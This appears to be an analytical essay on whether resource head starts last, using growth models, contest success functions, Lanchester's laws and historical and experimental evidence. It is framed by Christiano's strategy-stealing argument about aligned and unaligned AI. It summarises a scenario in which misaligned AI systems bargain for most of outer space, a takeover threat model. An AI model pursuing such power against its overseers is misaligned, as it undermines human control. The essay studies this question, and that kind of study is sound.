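# Do Resource Head Starts Last? Evidence from Military and Economic History, and Its Bearing on AI

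## What a resource head start is, and the argument about AI that rests on it

A resource head start means having more useful resources than one's rivals when a competition begins. The resources may be money, weapons, people, knowledge or, in recent writing on artificial intelligence, computing power. Military historians, economists and political scientists have studied how often the side that starts with more also ends with more, and what happened when it did not. The question also matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. Some people in that field hope that AI that does what its makers intend could hold off later, harmful AI if it comes first and commands most of the world's resources.

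### Terms

If one navy has 40 warships and builds 2 more a year, and another has 10 and builds 5 more a year, the first has a head start of four to one. It is the incumbent, the side that begins with more, and the other navy is the challenger. A challenger can also be a side that arrives late, such as a firm entering a market where another firm already sells to 90% of customers.

A navy's stock is the ships it already has afloat, and its flow is the ships it can launch in a year. The incumbent has the larger stock but the smaller flow, and if neither side loses a ship, the fleets draw level at 60 after ten years. Persistence means that the incumbent is still ahead after a stated time. Its lead persists over five years (50 ships against 35) but not over fifteen (70 against 85). Companies and countries also have stocks, such as market share and accumulated capital, and flows, such as a year's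 research output or saving.

### The argument from 99 to 1

The argument about AI assumes that humans start far ahead of unaligned AI. AI is aligned if it pursues what its human principals intend, and unaligned if it pursues something else. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might then hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources end up serving human purposes "in expectation", that is, on average over the possible outcomes. The hope rests on dividing the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, there are a hundred equal competitors, and none should expect to do better than the others. Each ends up with about 1% on average, so the 99 human groups together have 99%.

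Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took this step from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her setting, players each choose an action from the same menu, and a rule divides one unit of "shares" among them, where no player can receive a negative amount. The division may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric if a player's payoff depends on what everybody did and not on who the player is. Taylor's theorem concerns a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. If the game is symmetric and the coalition knows the policies of everyone outside it, it has a policy that yields at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

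The proof shows how the majority can copy its rival's policy. Suppose there are 1,000 players, of whom 10 form the rival coalition and 990 the majority, so that k is 100. The rival's policy is a probability distribution over the joint moves of its ten members. The majority splits into 99 teams of ten, and each team draws its moves from that distribution, independently of the other teams. By symmetry, the rival and the 99 teams all expect equal shares, so the rival expects 1% of the total and the majority 99%. Taylor points out that the majority needs no better coordination than its opponent, since only the ten members of a team have to act together. This matters because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and a secret shared by all 990 players would be hard to keep.

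The theorem guarantees a coalition at most a proportional share, and smaller majorities less than that. A coalition with 60% of the players falls short of two thirds, so it is guaranteed only half. A reader replied to Taylor that nobody can improve on this guarantee in general, because in some games coalitions just short of two thirds cannot get more than half. In other games a bare majority can take nearly everything. Taylor constructs one in which the shares go to whoever picked the most popular action. The majority picks an action at random from a long menu and all its members play it, while outsiders can only guess which one it is. How much a coalition gains from its size therefore depends on the rules of the contest as well.

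Christiano needs the strategy-stealing assumption of his title to extend the argument from a game to the world. He supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that people can decide later how to use the influence, which is important because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. Copying looks easiest when the strategy is to gather resources, since an aligned AI can do the same thing and the money goes to the humans instead. A majority can also copy a strategy of helping others who share one's values, but a minority cannot copy the majority's version because its values are less common.

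For the conclusion to follow, several things have to be true together:

- The humans' AI must be aligned, and about as capable for its share of resources as the rival. Christiano considers failure on this point the most important way for the assumption to break down.
- The contest must be roughly symmetric, with the same options open to both sides and the same reward for the same action.
- The majority must be able to learn what the rival is doing and translate it to its own circumstances. Taylor calls this a major problem, because the best way to gain resources depends on facts such as where one is, and it is not obvious how to read another agent's behaviour as a general method that works elsewhere.
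- The majority must put its resources into the contest about as fully as the rival does.
- The humans must have the 99% to begin with. The argument starts from the head start and does not explain how anyone would get it.

Christiano finds no clean argument for the assumption and lists eleven ways it could fail. He concludes that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason from. He adds that a real majority could do more than copy a minority's strategy, since it can often simply stop the minority from doing harm. In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected that the word "assumption" was misleading because he read the proposal as a goal, that people should work to make strategy-stealing possible. He argued that this goal makes sense only if the work is not too hard and success would bring most of what people want. Christiano replied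 that he had meant a premise for use in other arguments, and agreed that the research goal could use a better name.

Other people expect a lead to grow. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper from the policy research organisation RAND, discuss the belief that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals. They regard an all-out race driven by that belief as a serious danger to the United States. On Christiano's argument, a 99% share stays at about 99%, whereas people who hold this belief expect even a narrow lead in time to become a very wide lead in power.

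No one can check either idea directly, because no unaligned AI has yet held a settled share of the world's resources and competed with humanity for the rest for years. For AI, there are only carefully written fictional scenarios. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two misaligned AI systems face the United States and its aligned system, and would probably lose an all-out war. They still win three quarters of outer space by bargaining, because the aligned system wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a small certain portion to a gamble. The scenario is evidence only that a forecasting group thought this course of events plausible enough to write down. For wars, markets and national economies, there are records of what happened in many cases where one side began with several times the resources of the other. The contestants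 were all human, which limits what one can infer about AI.

### Reading the historical record

Three questions make the cases comparable. What was the ratio at the start? What preserved it or overturned it? How long did that take?

The ratio is hard to state because it depends on what one counts. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI, includes the battle of Hastings in 1066, where a few thousand Norman and allied troops defeated an Anglo-Saxon army drawn from a much larger kingdom. The English had the head start if one compares the territories behind the two armies, but the ratio of men on the field may have been much less lopsided. The ratio also depends on whether one counts stocks or flows. In the example of the two navies, anyone who counted only ships afloat would have favored the side that was going to fall behind.

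The mechanism that overturned the ratio matters more than the fact that it fell, since only the mechanism could carry over to another setting. The essay attributes the Norman victory to shock cavalry and the combined use of different kinds of troops, against an army poorly adapted to that style of fighting. To hold the country, the Normans then rebuilt landholding, law and church offices so that power ran through their own networks, which made them the incumbent. One campaign can therefore contain both a head start that failed and one that lasted, for different reasons. The holder of a lead has many chances to respond if it drains away over fifty years, but none if it disappears in an afternoon.

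Hastings also illustrates a hazard in choosing cases. People remember upsets and retell them more often than routine wins. Suppose the stronger side wins 90 contests out of 100, and later writers retell eight of the ten upsets but only nine of the 90 routine wins. A reader who collects the famous cases finds eight upsets among seventeen and concludes that the stronger side wins barely half the time. The same thing happens in business history, where biographers write about the newcomer that toppled a giant and not about the hundreds that went bankrupt. The remedy is to choose cases by how they began, which means listing every contest in which one side had, say, three times the resources of the other, and only then looking up who won. Where no such list exists, a famous case can still show that something is possible and how it happened, but not how often to expect it.

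A complete list of wars would still mislead, because wars are not a random sample of disputes. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he imagines two states that must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each state between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than war. More generally, let p be state A's chance of victory, and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. If neither state likes to gamble, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>.

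If one side has a large head start and would win nine times in ten, war is worth $70 to the stronger state and minus $10 to the weaker. Both then prefer any split that gives the stronger state more than $70 to war, so the weaker state should concede most of what is at stake without fighting. The stronger state gains a lot from its superior resources, but the list of wars doesn't include the case because no war took place.

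Wars break out when something prevents the bargain. If both states are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give them both that much. Fearon takes this idea from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon argues that rational leaders can disagree because each side knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them. His other main explanation for war is that one side cannot trust the other to keep a deal, for instance because the other is growing stronger and will be tempted to ask for more later.

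Fearon was explaining why wars happen, so applying his argument to the historical record is a further inference. A weak state that chooses to fight is more likely than most weak states to have some strength that a count of men and money misses, or at least to believe that it does. Victory rates in wars therefore probably understate what a lead in resources is worth across all disputes, including those that never led to war. But a weak state may also fight at very poor odds because it expects the stronger side to break any agreement, and such wars add easy victories for the stronger side, which pushes the bias the other way. Settlements can also favour the weak, because in Fearon's formula the stronger side will accept less as its own cost of war rises. With a 90% chance of victory and a cost equal to 70% of the prize, it would take as little as 20%. This is roughly the position of the aligned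 system in the AI Futures Project's story.

The remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as a "long" lead. A firm that has led its market for ten years may seem to have some lasting advantage, but we can't tell without knowing how long a leader would stay in front by chance. Suppose a leader is 30 percentage points ahead of the runner-up, and chance alone moves the gap up or down each year, typically by 5 points. Random yearly moves partly cancel, so after ten years the gap has typically shifted by only about 16 points (5 times the square root of 10), and the leader is still in front with a probability of about 97%. Ten years at the top are then no sign of a special advantage. If the typical yearly move is 20 points, the probability falls to about 68%, and if nine leaders out of ten kept their place for a decade, that would need some explanation beyond chance. The economist John Sutton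 turned this kind of comparison into a formal test for market leaders.

Christiano's argument sets a stricter benchmark than staying ahead. A majority that begins with 99% of resources should end with about 99%. Most historians would count an incumbent that falls from 99% to 90% over a century as a lasting success, since it is still far ahead, but it misses this benchmark because its rival's share has grown tenfold.

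## When a lead grows, holds or shrinks: models of cumulative advantage and their tests

Whether a leader keeps its share of the total depends largely on how its size affects its growth. The two navies in the earlier example launch a fixed number of ships each year, however many they already have. Other resources help produce more of themselves. A firm can reinvest its profits, and a popular song attracts new listeners because people notice what others are playing. Social scientists call this cumulative advantage, meaning that having more makes it easier to gain more. The sociologist Robert Merton named it the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. Cumulative advantage does not guarantee that a lead will widen, because the smaller side also benefits from its own growth.

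### The growth rule

One equation covers the main cases:

dx/dt = r·x<sup>a</sup>

Here x is the amount of resources an actor has, dx/dt is how fast that amount grows, r is a constant that sets the pace, and a is the returns exponent. Dividing both sides by x gives growth as a proportion of size, r·x<sup>a − 1</sup>. If a is 1, this proportion equals r at every size, so two actors with the same r grow by the same percentage and the ratio between them stays constant. If a is below 1, percentage growth slows as an actor gets larger, so the ratio between the larger and smaller actor shrinks. If a is above 1, the larger actor has the higher percentage growth, so the ratio increases.

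To find the sizes at a given time, collect the x terms on one side (x<sup>−a</sup> dx = r dt) and integrate from the starting size x<sub>0</sub>. For every a except 1, the result is

x<sup>1 − a</sup> = x<sub>0</sub><sup>1 − a</sup> + (1 − a)·r·t

and for a = 1 it is x = x<sub>0</sub>·e<sup>rt</sup>, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Suppose a leader starts with 10 units and a follower with 1, and both have the same r. When a is 0.5, the square root of each actor's size rises by rt/2. By the time rt reaches 20, the leader's square root has risen from 3.16 to 13.16 and the follower's from 1 to 11, so they have 173 and 121 units. When a is 2, each actor's 1/x falls by rt. The leader's 1/x starts at 0.1 and reaches zero when rt is 0.1, so its size becomes infinite. The follower's 1/x has only fallen from 1 to 0.9 by then, so the follower has 1.11 units.

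| a | rt | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 173 | 121 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 73.9 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.05 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 100 | 1.10 | 91 |
| 2 | 0.1 | infinite | 1.11 | infinite |

The follower starts at size 1, so r is also its initial growth rate. If that rate is 5% a year and a is 0.5, a ten-to-one lead falls to five to one after about 30 years, two to one after about 170 years and 1.4 to one after 400 years. If a is 2, at the same initial rate, the leader's size becomes infinite after two years. No real resource does that, so an exponent of 2 can only describe a stretch of growth before the actor runs short of materials, customers or something else.

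The ratio and the gap can also move in opposite directions. With a at 0.5, the leader starts 9 units ahead and ends 52 ahead, although its proportional lead has almost disappeared. Whether the ratio or the gap matters depends on the contest.

### When the challenger grows faster

Challengers often have a higher r than the incumbent as well as a smaller start. If a is 1, the challenger catches up when x<sub>i</sub>·e<sup>g<sub>i</sub>t</sup> equals x<sub>c</sub>·e<sup>g<sub>c</sub>t</sup>, where x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>c</sub> are the starting sizes of incumbent and challenger and g<sub>i</sub> and g<sub>c</sub> are their growth rates. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

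t = ln(x<sub>i</sub>/x<sub>c</sub>) / (g<sub>c</sub> − g<sub>i</sub>)

If the incumbent starts with 100 times the challenger's resources and grows by 10% a year while the challenger grows by 20%, the challenger catches up after ln(100)/0.10 ≈ 46 years with continuous growth, or 53 years with annual compounding. An actor that began with 99% of all resources would therefore hold only half after about 50 years.

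Catch-up time is proportional to the logarithm of the starting ratio. At the same growth rates, a tenfold lead lasts 23 years and a 100-fold lead lasts 46. Halving the difference in growth rates doubles the catch-up time, to 92 years for the 100-fold lead. With a = 1, an incumbent can usually gain more time by narrowing the difference in growth rates than by adding to its head start.

When a is not 1, a faster challenger has either a much easier or a much harder task. Biologists who study the origin of life have worked out these cases, because molecules that copy themselves also compete. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) uses the same growth rule in different notation and repeats three labels from earlier work: "survival of everybody" for an exponent below 1, "survival of the fittest" for an exponent of 1, and "survival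 of the common" for an exponent above 1.

Survival of everybody occurs among short self-copying strands of genetic material. A new copy tends to stick to its template, and a strand stuck to its copy cannot make another. Strands block each other more as their number grows, and the exponent a is near 1/2. Karev and Koonin show that the shares then settle in proportion to r<sup>1/(1 − a)</sup>, which is r squared when a is 1/2. Starting size does not affect these shares, so a challenger that begins 100 times smaller but has twice the r ends up with four times as much as the incumbent. Chance can still eliminate the slower copiers when there are few strands in total. In the simulations of *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, nearly all types coexisted when the population was large and their copying rates were similar.

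Survival of the common occurs when the molecules produce enzymes that help them copy themselves, so that each molecule copies faster when there are more of its own kind. The result can be what *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* calls a "once-forever" decision, in which a more efficient newcomer cannot replace an established type. When the growth exponent a is 2, the actor with the larger product of efficiency and starting amount (r·x<sub>0</sub>) wins. A challenger with 10% of the total must therefore be more than nine times as efficient as an incumbent with the rest, and a challenger with 1% must be more than 99 times as efficient. Karev and Koonin cite the past growth of the world's population as an example of an exponent of 2. That growth has since slowed, as all growth of this kind eventually must.

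### Early luck and lock-in

The growth rule leaves out chance, which matters most when both sides are small. The simplest model that includes it is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. A colour's chance of gaining the next ball is proportional to the number it already has, so the urn is a random version of growth with a = 1.

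The share of red balls eventually settles, but every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The first few draws largely determine the final share. If the first draw is red, red leads by two to one and has a two-thirds chance of winning the next draw. By the thousandth draw, a new ball moves the share by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so later draws can almost never undo the luck of the first few.

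A head start protects its holder from this luck. If the urn begins with 10 red balls and 1 blue ball, red's expected final share is 10/11, and the probability that blue ends up with the majority is only 1 in 1,024 (one half to the tenth power). Each colour's expected share always equals its starting share, so the urn meets Christiano's benchmark on average, without anyone copying anyone's strategy.

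Mathematicians have generalised the urn by making the chance of gaining the next ball proportional to x<sup>p</sup>, where x is the number of balls a bin already has and p corresponds to a. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* treats the bins as competing products and the balls as customers. In the long run, one product gets all but a negligible share of the customers if p is above 1, while the shares even out if p is below 1.

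In the intermediate case, where p is above 1/2 but below 1, the shares of two bins both drift towards 50%, yet from some point onwards one of them is always ahead. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* uses the term "eventual leadership" for one bin staying ahead without taking everything. A historian who checked only whether the incumbent was still ahead would conclude that the lead had lasted, even though it had become negligible as a share of the total.

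When the feedback exponent p is above 1, an early majority is very hard to dislodge. In *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, Oliveira proves that if there are already many balls and one bin has more than half of them, its share will almost certainly never fall much below its current level. But the losing bin may keep growing for a long time. According to *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023), when there are two bins, the chance that the loser passes a given size falls off as that size to the power −(p − 1). With p at 1.3, the chance only halves for each tenfold increase in size, so some losers become enormous. The same paper notes that real monopolies are usually weaker than the model predicts, and that there are often several very large competitors.

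W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) uses a similar model to explain how a market might settle on one technology by accident. Two new technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose a person's preference is worth 10 points and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. As long as neither technology is far ahead, everyone follows their own taste and the lead wanders as it would in a series of coin tosses. Once B is 11 adopters ahead, even people who prefer A do better by choosing B, so everyone chooses B from then on and the market is locked in.

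Lock-in is certain to happen eventually in this model, after an average of 121 adopters (11 squared) with these numbers, but nobody can predict which technology will win. Arthur also showed that the winner can be the worse choice in the long run. A might have improved faster than B if people had kept using it, but each adopter compares only current benefits. The model often overstates the incumbent's advantage, because the number of points per adopter never declines. If B has 1,000 adopters, a newcomer must be worth more than 1,000 extra points to win anybody over. In most real markets the thousandth fellow user adds much less than the tenth, which lowers the barrier.

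Preferential attachment applies the idea to networks. In the model that Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published in 1999, a network gains one member at a time, and each newcomer connects to existing members with probability proportional to the number of links they already have. On average, a member's links grow with the square root of the network's age divided by its age when that member joined. A member who joined when the network was a hundredth of its present age has, on average, ten times as many links as one who has just joined. The ratio between any two existing members' links stays the same on average, so this is again a = 1, with a pace that slows as the network grows.

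The model predicts a "power law", a pattern in which a few members have an enormous number of links and most have hardly any. Wealth, city sizes and book sales look similar, but this doesn't show that cumulative advantage produced them. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) point out in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* that small differences in some hidden quality can produce the same pattern if success rises steeply with quality. Past success also predicts future success wherever some people are better than others. To find out how much of a lead comes from having been ahead, a researcher has to assign the lead at random or run the same contest several times.

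### Experiments with popularity

In the Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same contest several times (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). On a website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The others joined one of eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world, so any difference between worlds came from chance and from visitors' influence on each other.

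When participants could see what others had chosen, popular songs were more popular, unpopular ones were less popular, and it was harder to predict which songs would succeed. These effects were stronger when the website listed the songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices more prominent. Quality, as judged by participants who had no information about others' choices, still affected success. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but results varied widely in between. Watts later described a song that ranked 26th of 48 in quality, but first in one of the groups that could see others' choices and 40th in another.

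These results show that popularity brings more popularity, so the equivalent of a is above 0. They do not show whether it is above or below 1, because the researchers did not measure how a song's pull changed with the size of its lead. Salganik and Watts's *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) came closer to testing head starts by reversing the popularity ranking, so that new visitors saw the least popular songs at the top. Most songs' real popularity moved towards their false rank, but the very best songs recovered over time. This fits a model in which a is below 1 and songs differ in r. In such a model, an undeserved lead can last for a while, but the starting position eventually stops mattering.

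*Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments on four real websites. The researchers gave a random selection of projects or people an early boost, then compared their later success with that of the rest. They donated to 100 of 200 crowdfunding projects on Kickstarter that had received nothing so far, and added a dozen signatures each to 100 of 200 new petitions on Change.org. The other two sites were Epinions, which published product reviews, and Wikipedia, where the editors studied were among the most productive 1%. The figures below come from University College London's summary, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014).

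| Website | Random boost | Later success | Without boost | With boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | a donation | another donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | a positive rating | a "very helpful" rating within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | an award | another award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | 12 signatures | another signature | 52% | 66% |

A second set of experiments tested whether larger boosts brought proportionately larger gains. Twice as much money did not bring twice as much success. Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, said the boosts had much more effect on those who started with very little. In the growth rule, a is below 1 if doubling x less than doubles dx/dt.

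The petition result was weak, however, because the difference between the boosted petitions, which drew 2.32 further signatures on average, and the others, which drew 1.74, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.079). Van de Rijt and three co-authors therefore tried again in the 2016 study with 400 petitions that they wrote themselves, all asking American state governments for measures against inequality. They started each petition with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported the cause. After the researchers excluded people who had signed many of the petitions, the four groups averaged 0.47, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81 new signatures.

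From these numbers, the exponent a is roughly 0.2. The best-supported petitions began with 11.8 times as many signatures as the least-supported ones and drew 1.7 times as many new ones, and 11.8<sup>0.22</sup> is about 1.7. With the repeat signers included, the averages for the bottom and top groups are 4.13 and 4.49, which is consistent with an exponent of zero. The researchers calculated that it took about 150 initial signatures to gain one extra.

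The experiment measures only one kind of feedback, the effect of seeing a larger number next to a petition. The site also promotes popular petitions to more readers, but the experiment's petitions never had enough signatures for that. The researchers think the combined effect could be much stronger. The head start in the experiment lasted, but it did not produce extra growth. Counting every signer, petitions that started with 59 signatures ended with about 63 on average, and those that started with 5 ended with about 9. The gap stayed at about 54 signatures, while the ratio fell from nearly twelve to one to about seven to one.

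### Experience, spillovers and forgetting

Firms also gain an advantage from having produced more than their rivals, because workers and managers learn from practice. Economists call this learning by doing and describe it with a learning curve, which links the cost of one unit to the total number produced. A learning rate of 20% means that the cost falls by a fifth each time the total doubles. At that rate, a firm that has made 10 million units can make the next one for 48% of what it costs a rival that has made 1 million.

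A cost advantage of this size does not by itself make a lead grow. With a 20% learning rate, the cost of a unit is proportional to Q<sup>−0.32</sup>, where Q is total past output. If two firms spend the same fixed budget each year, each adds output in proportion to Q<sup>0.32</sup>, so a is 0.32 and the newcomer gains on the leader. The leader's advantage compounds only if its budget also grows with its output. If spending rises in direct proportion to Q, a becomes 1.32 and the ratio of the leader's total output to the newcomer's grows. Which case applies depends on profits, lenders and how many customers the firm can find, so it cannot be determined from the learning curve alone.

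The best evidence on how much of this advantage stays with the leader comes from memory chips. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied 32 firms that sold seven successive generations of chips between 1974 and 1992. As much as 90% of a factory's output may be faulty early in a chip's life, but with practice the share can drop below 10%. They had quarterly sales for each firm but no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, assuming that each firm chose its output in response to its rivals' output. The average learning rate was 20%.

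They also estimated how much a firm learns from chips that others have made. One extra chip made by a rival added about as much to a firm's experience as 0.3 of a chip of its own, whether the rival was in the same country or abroad. These spillovers shrink a lead considerably. In the earlier example of firms with 10 million and 1 million chips, spillovers between the two give the leader the equivalent of 10.3 million chips of experience and the follower 4 million, so the leader's cost is 74% of the follower's instead of 48%. If other firms have made another 40 million chips, the two firms' experience rises to 22.3 million and 16 million, and the leader's cost is 90% of the follower's. An outside total that large is realistic, since Irwin and Klenow found that the rest of the world had typically made more than three times as many chips as any single firm.

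Spillovers can shrink a lead even where a is 1. If each actor grows in proportion to its own resources plus 0.3 times its rival's, with r at 5% a year, a tenfold lead falls to 2.6 to one in 20 years. This happens because the follower initially gains from ten units of its rival's resources, while the leader gains from only one.

The economists' estimate of spillovers is less certain than their estimate of the learning rate. It ranges from about 0.2 to 0.4, depending on how strongly they assume buyers respond to prices. They also could not tell how the knowledge spread. If engineers changed jobs or firms traded information, the leader may have received something in return for what it lost.

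Irwin and Klenow found that learning carried over substantially from one generation of chips to the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from the 16K chip to the 64K chip, seven firms entered without experience of the earlier type and five left. A leader had to win its advantage again every three to five years, when a new generation arrived. Irwin and Klenow therefore doubted that Japan's government could secure a permanent lead for its chipmakers by subsidising one generation.

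Resources can lose value even when nobody copies them. Suppose the two navies, with 40 ships and 10, each launch 2 ships a year and scrap 5% of their fleet. The larger navy scraps 2 ships a year and stays at 40, while the smaller one grows towards 40. The gap of 30 ships halves every 14 years, whereas without scrapping it would stay at 30. Depreciation erodes the lead in this way when additions rise less than proportionally with size. When a is 1 and both sides lose the same percentage, it slows them equally and does not have this effect.

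Experience also loses value as people leave and routines lapse, and some of what a team learns applies only where it learned it. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that chipmakers lost some of their knowledge when they moved a new process out of the plant that developed it. The economist Lanier Benkard measured forgetting in *Learning and Forgetting: The Dynamics of Aircraft Production* (2000), using records of the labour that went into each of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliners. Labour per aircraft fell while production was growing, as a learning curve predicts, but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. An ordinary learning curve can't explain that rise, because it depends on total past output, which never falls.

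Benkard concluded that the company was losing about 4% of its accumulated experience a month, and that only part of what it knew carried over to a new version of the aircraft. At that rate, half of any past lead in experience disappears in 17 months. A factory that builds one aircraft a month ends up with about 25 aircraft's worth of experience, however many it built in earlier years. If a challenger keeps building two a month, its experience settles at about 50, and the incumbent no longer benefits from its longer history.

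## How larger resources turn into victory in war

The growth rule describes how much each side has. Economists work out how much a surplus helps in a fight with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning based on the resources both sides commit.

### Ratios and differences

The most common version depends only on the ratio between the two sides. If the stronger side commits R times as much as the weaker, its chance of winning is

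p = R<sup>m</sup>/(R<sup>m</sup> + 1)

The higher m is, the more a given resource advantage raises the stronger side's chance of winning. A side with twice the resources wins two contests in three when m is 1, and four in five when m is 2. When the resource ratio is 99 to 1, the weaker side's chance is 1% if m is 1 and about 0.01% if m is 2.

| Ratio R | Stronger side's chance, m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
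|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| 99 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this formula to study lobbying and other competitions in which people spend money to win a prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, explains that p can also stand for the share of the prize that a side takes. When m is 1, each side's share of the prize equals its share of the resources, so a majority with 99% meets Christiano's benchmark exactly. If the prize then supplies the resources for another contest, the new resource ratio is R<sup>m</sup>, and m has the same role as the returns exponent in the growth rule. After one contest, a ten-to-one lead becomes 100 to one if m is 2, and about three to one if m is 0.5.

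Hirshleifer thought the ratio form unsuitable for many conflicts. It implies that a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent spends. A country that surrenders usually keeps something, because the victor finds it costly to locate and extract everything of value even when nobody resists. He proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the two commitments, C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub>:

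p<sub>1</sub> = 1/(1 + e<sup>k(C<sub>2</sub> − C<sub>1</sub>)</sup>)

The parameter k sets how much each extra unit of resources counts. With k at 0.04, a side with 100 units beats a side with 50 about 88% of the time. A side that commits nothing against 100 units still has about a 2% chance of winning, or gets about a 2% share.

Rivals can also remain at peace under the difference form, but not under the ratio form. Suppose two rivals spend nothing on arms and divide the prize equally. Under the ratio form, either could take the whole prize by spending a penny, so both will arm. Under the difference form, with k at 0.04 and a prize worth 100 units, the first unit of spending raises the spender's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That increase is worth about one unit, the same as its cost, so neither side gains by starting to arm.

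The difference form also allows one side to give in. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 400 units to one side and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 units and gets 93% of the prize, while the second commits none and gets 7%. Weak states do sometimes submit without a fight, but the ratio form cannot produce this outcome.

The difference form also has an awkward implication. With the same k, an army of 1,050 facing 1,000 has the same odds as an army of 50 facing nobody. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply on a uniform battlefield where both sides are well informed and their weapons stay equally effective throughout. He expected the difference form to apply where the loser has refuges, information is poor and the victor tires.

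### Lanchester's laws

Contest success functions give each side's odds of winning but do not model the fighting. In work published during the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled how fast each army destroys the other. He found that the rate depends on how many soldiers can fight at once.

Suppose two armies meet in a narrow pass, where only n men from each side can fight at a time. Let A and B be the numbers still alive, and let α and β be the rates at which one soldier of army A and one of army B kill opponents. Army A loses βn men an hour and army B loses αn. The losses stay in the same proportion however many men wait behind the front, so

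α(A<sub>0</sub> − A) = β(B<sub>0</sub> − B)

where A<sub>0</sub> and B<sub>0</sub> are the starting numbers. This is the linear law. If the soldiers are equally good, 100 men beat 50 and have 50 left. The smaller army needs twice the quality per man to fight to a draw. The same law holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force fires more shots but also offers more targets. Each side's losses are then proportional to A × B, and dividing one rate by the other again gives a constant.

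Modern weapons often let every soldier aim at any enemy within range. Army A's losses then depend on how many men in army B are shooting, and the reverse:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives αA dA = βB dB. Integrating both sides from the start of the battle gives the square law:

α(A<sub>0</sub>² − A²) = β(B<sub>0</sub>² − B²)

Under Lanchester's square law, an army's fighting strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. When 100 men fight 50 equally good opponents to the end, about 87 of the 100 survive (the square root of 100² − 50²). The smaller army would need four times the quality per man to draw. At first, the larger army kills twice as many men an hour as the smaller one, and the smaller one has half as many to lose, so it shrinks four times as fast in percentage terms.

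Under the square law, an army gains by concentrating its forces. Suppose two armies have 100 men each, but one sends its men forward in two groups of 50. The undivided army has 87 men left after beating the first group and 71 after beating the second, although neither side had a head start. A defender can reduce the advantage of numbers by fighting where the larger army cannot spread out, because the battle then follows the linear law more closely.

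In Lanchester's equations, the side with the greater strength, after allowing for quality, always wins. Hirshleifer points out that this corresponds to the ratio form with an infinite m. In the ratio form, a side's odds of winning equal the ratio of its strength to its opponent's, raised to the power m. A side that is 10% stronger therefore has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 72% if m is 10 and almost 100% if m is 100.

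### What battles show about the formulas

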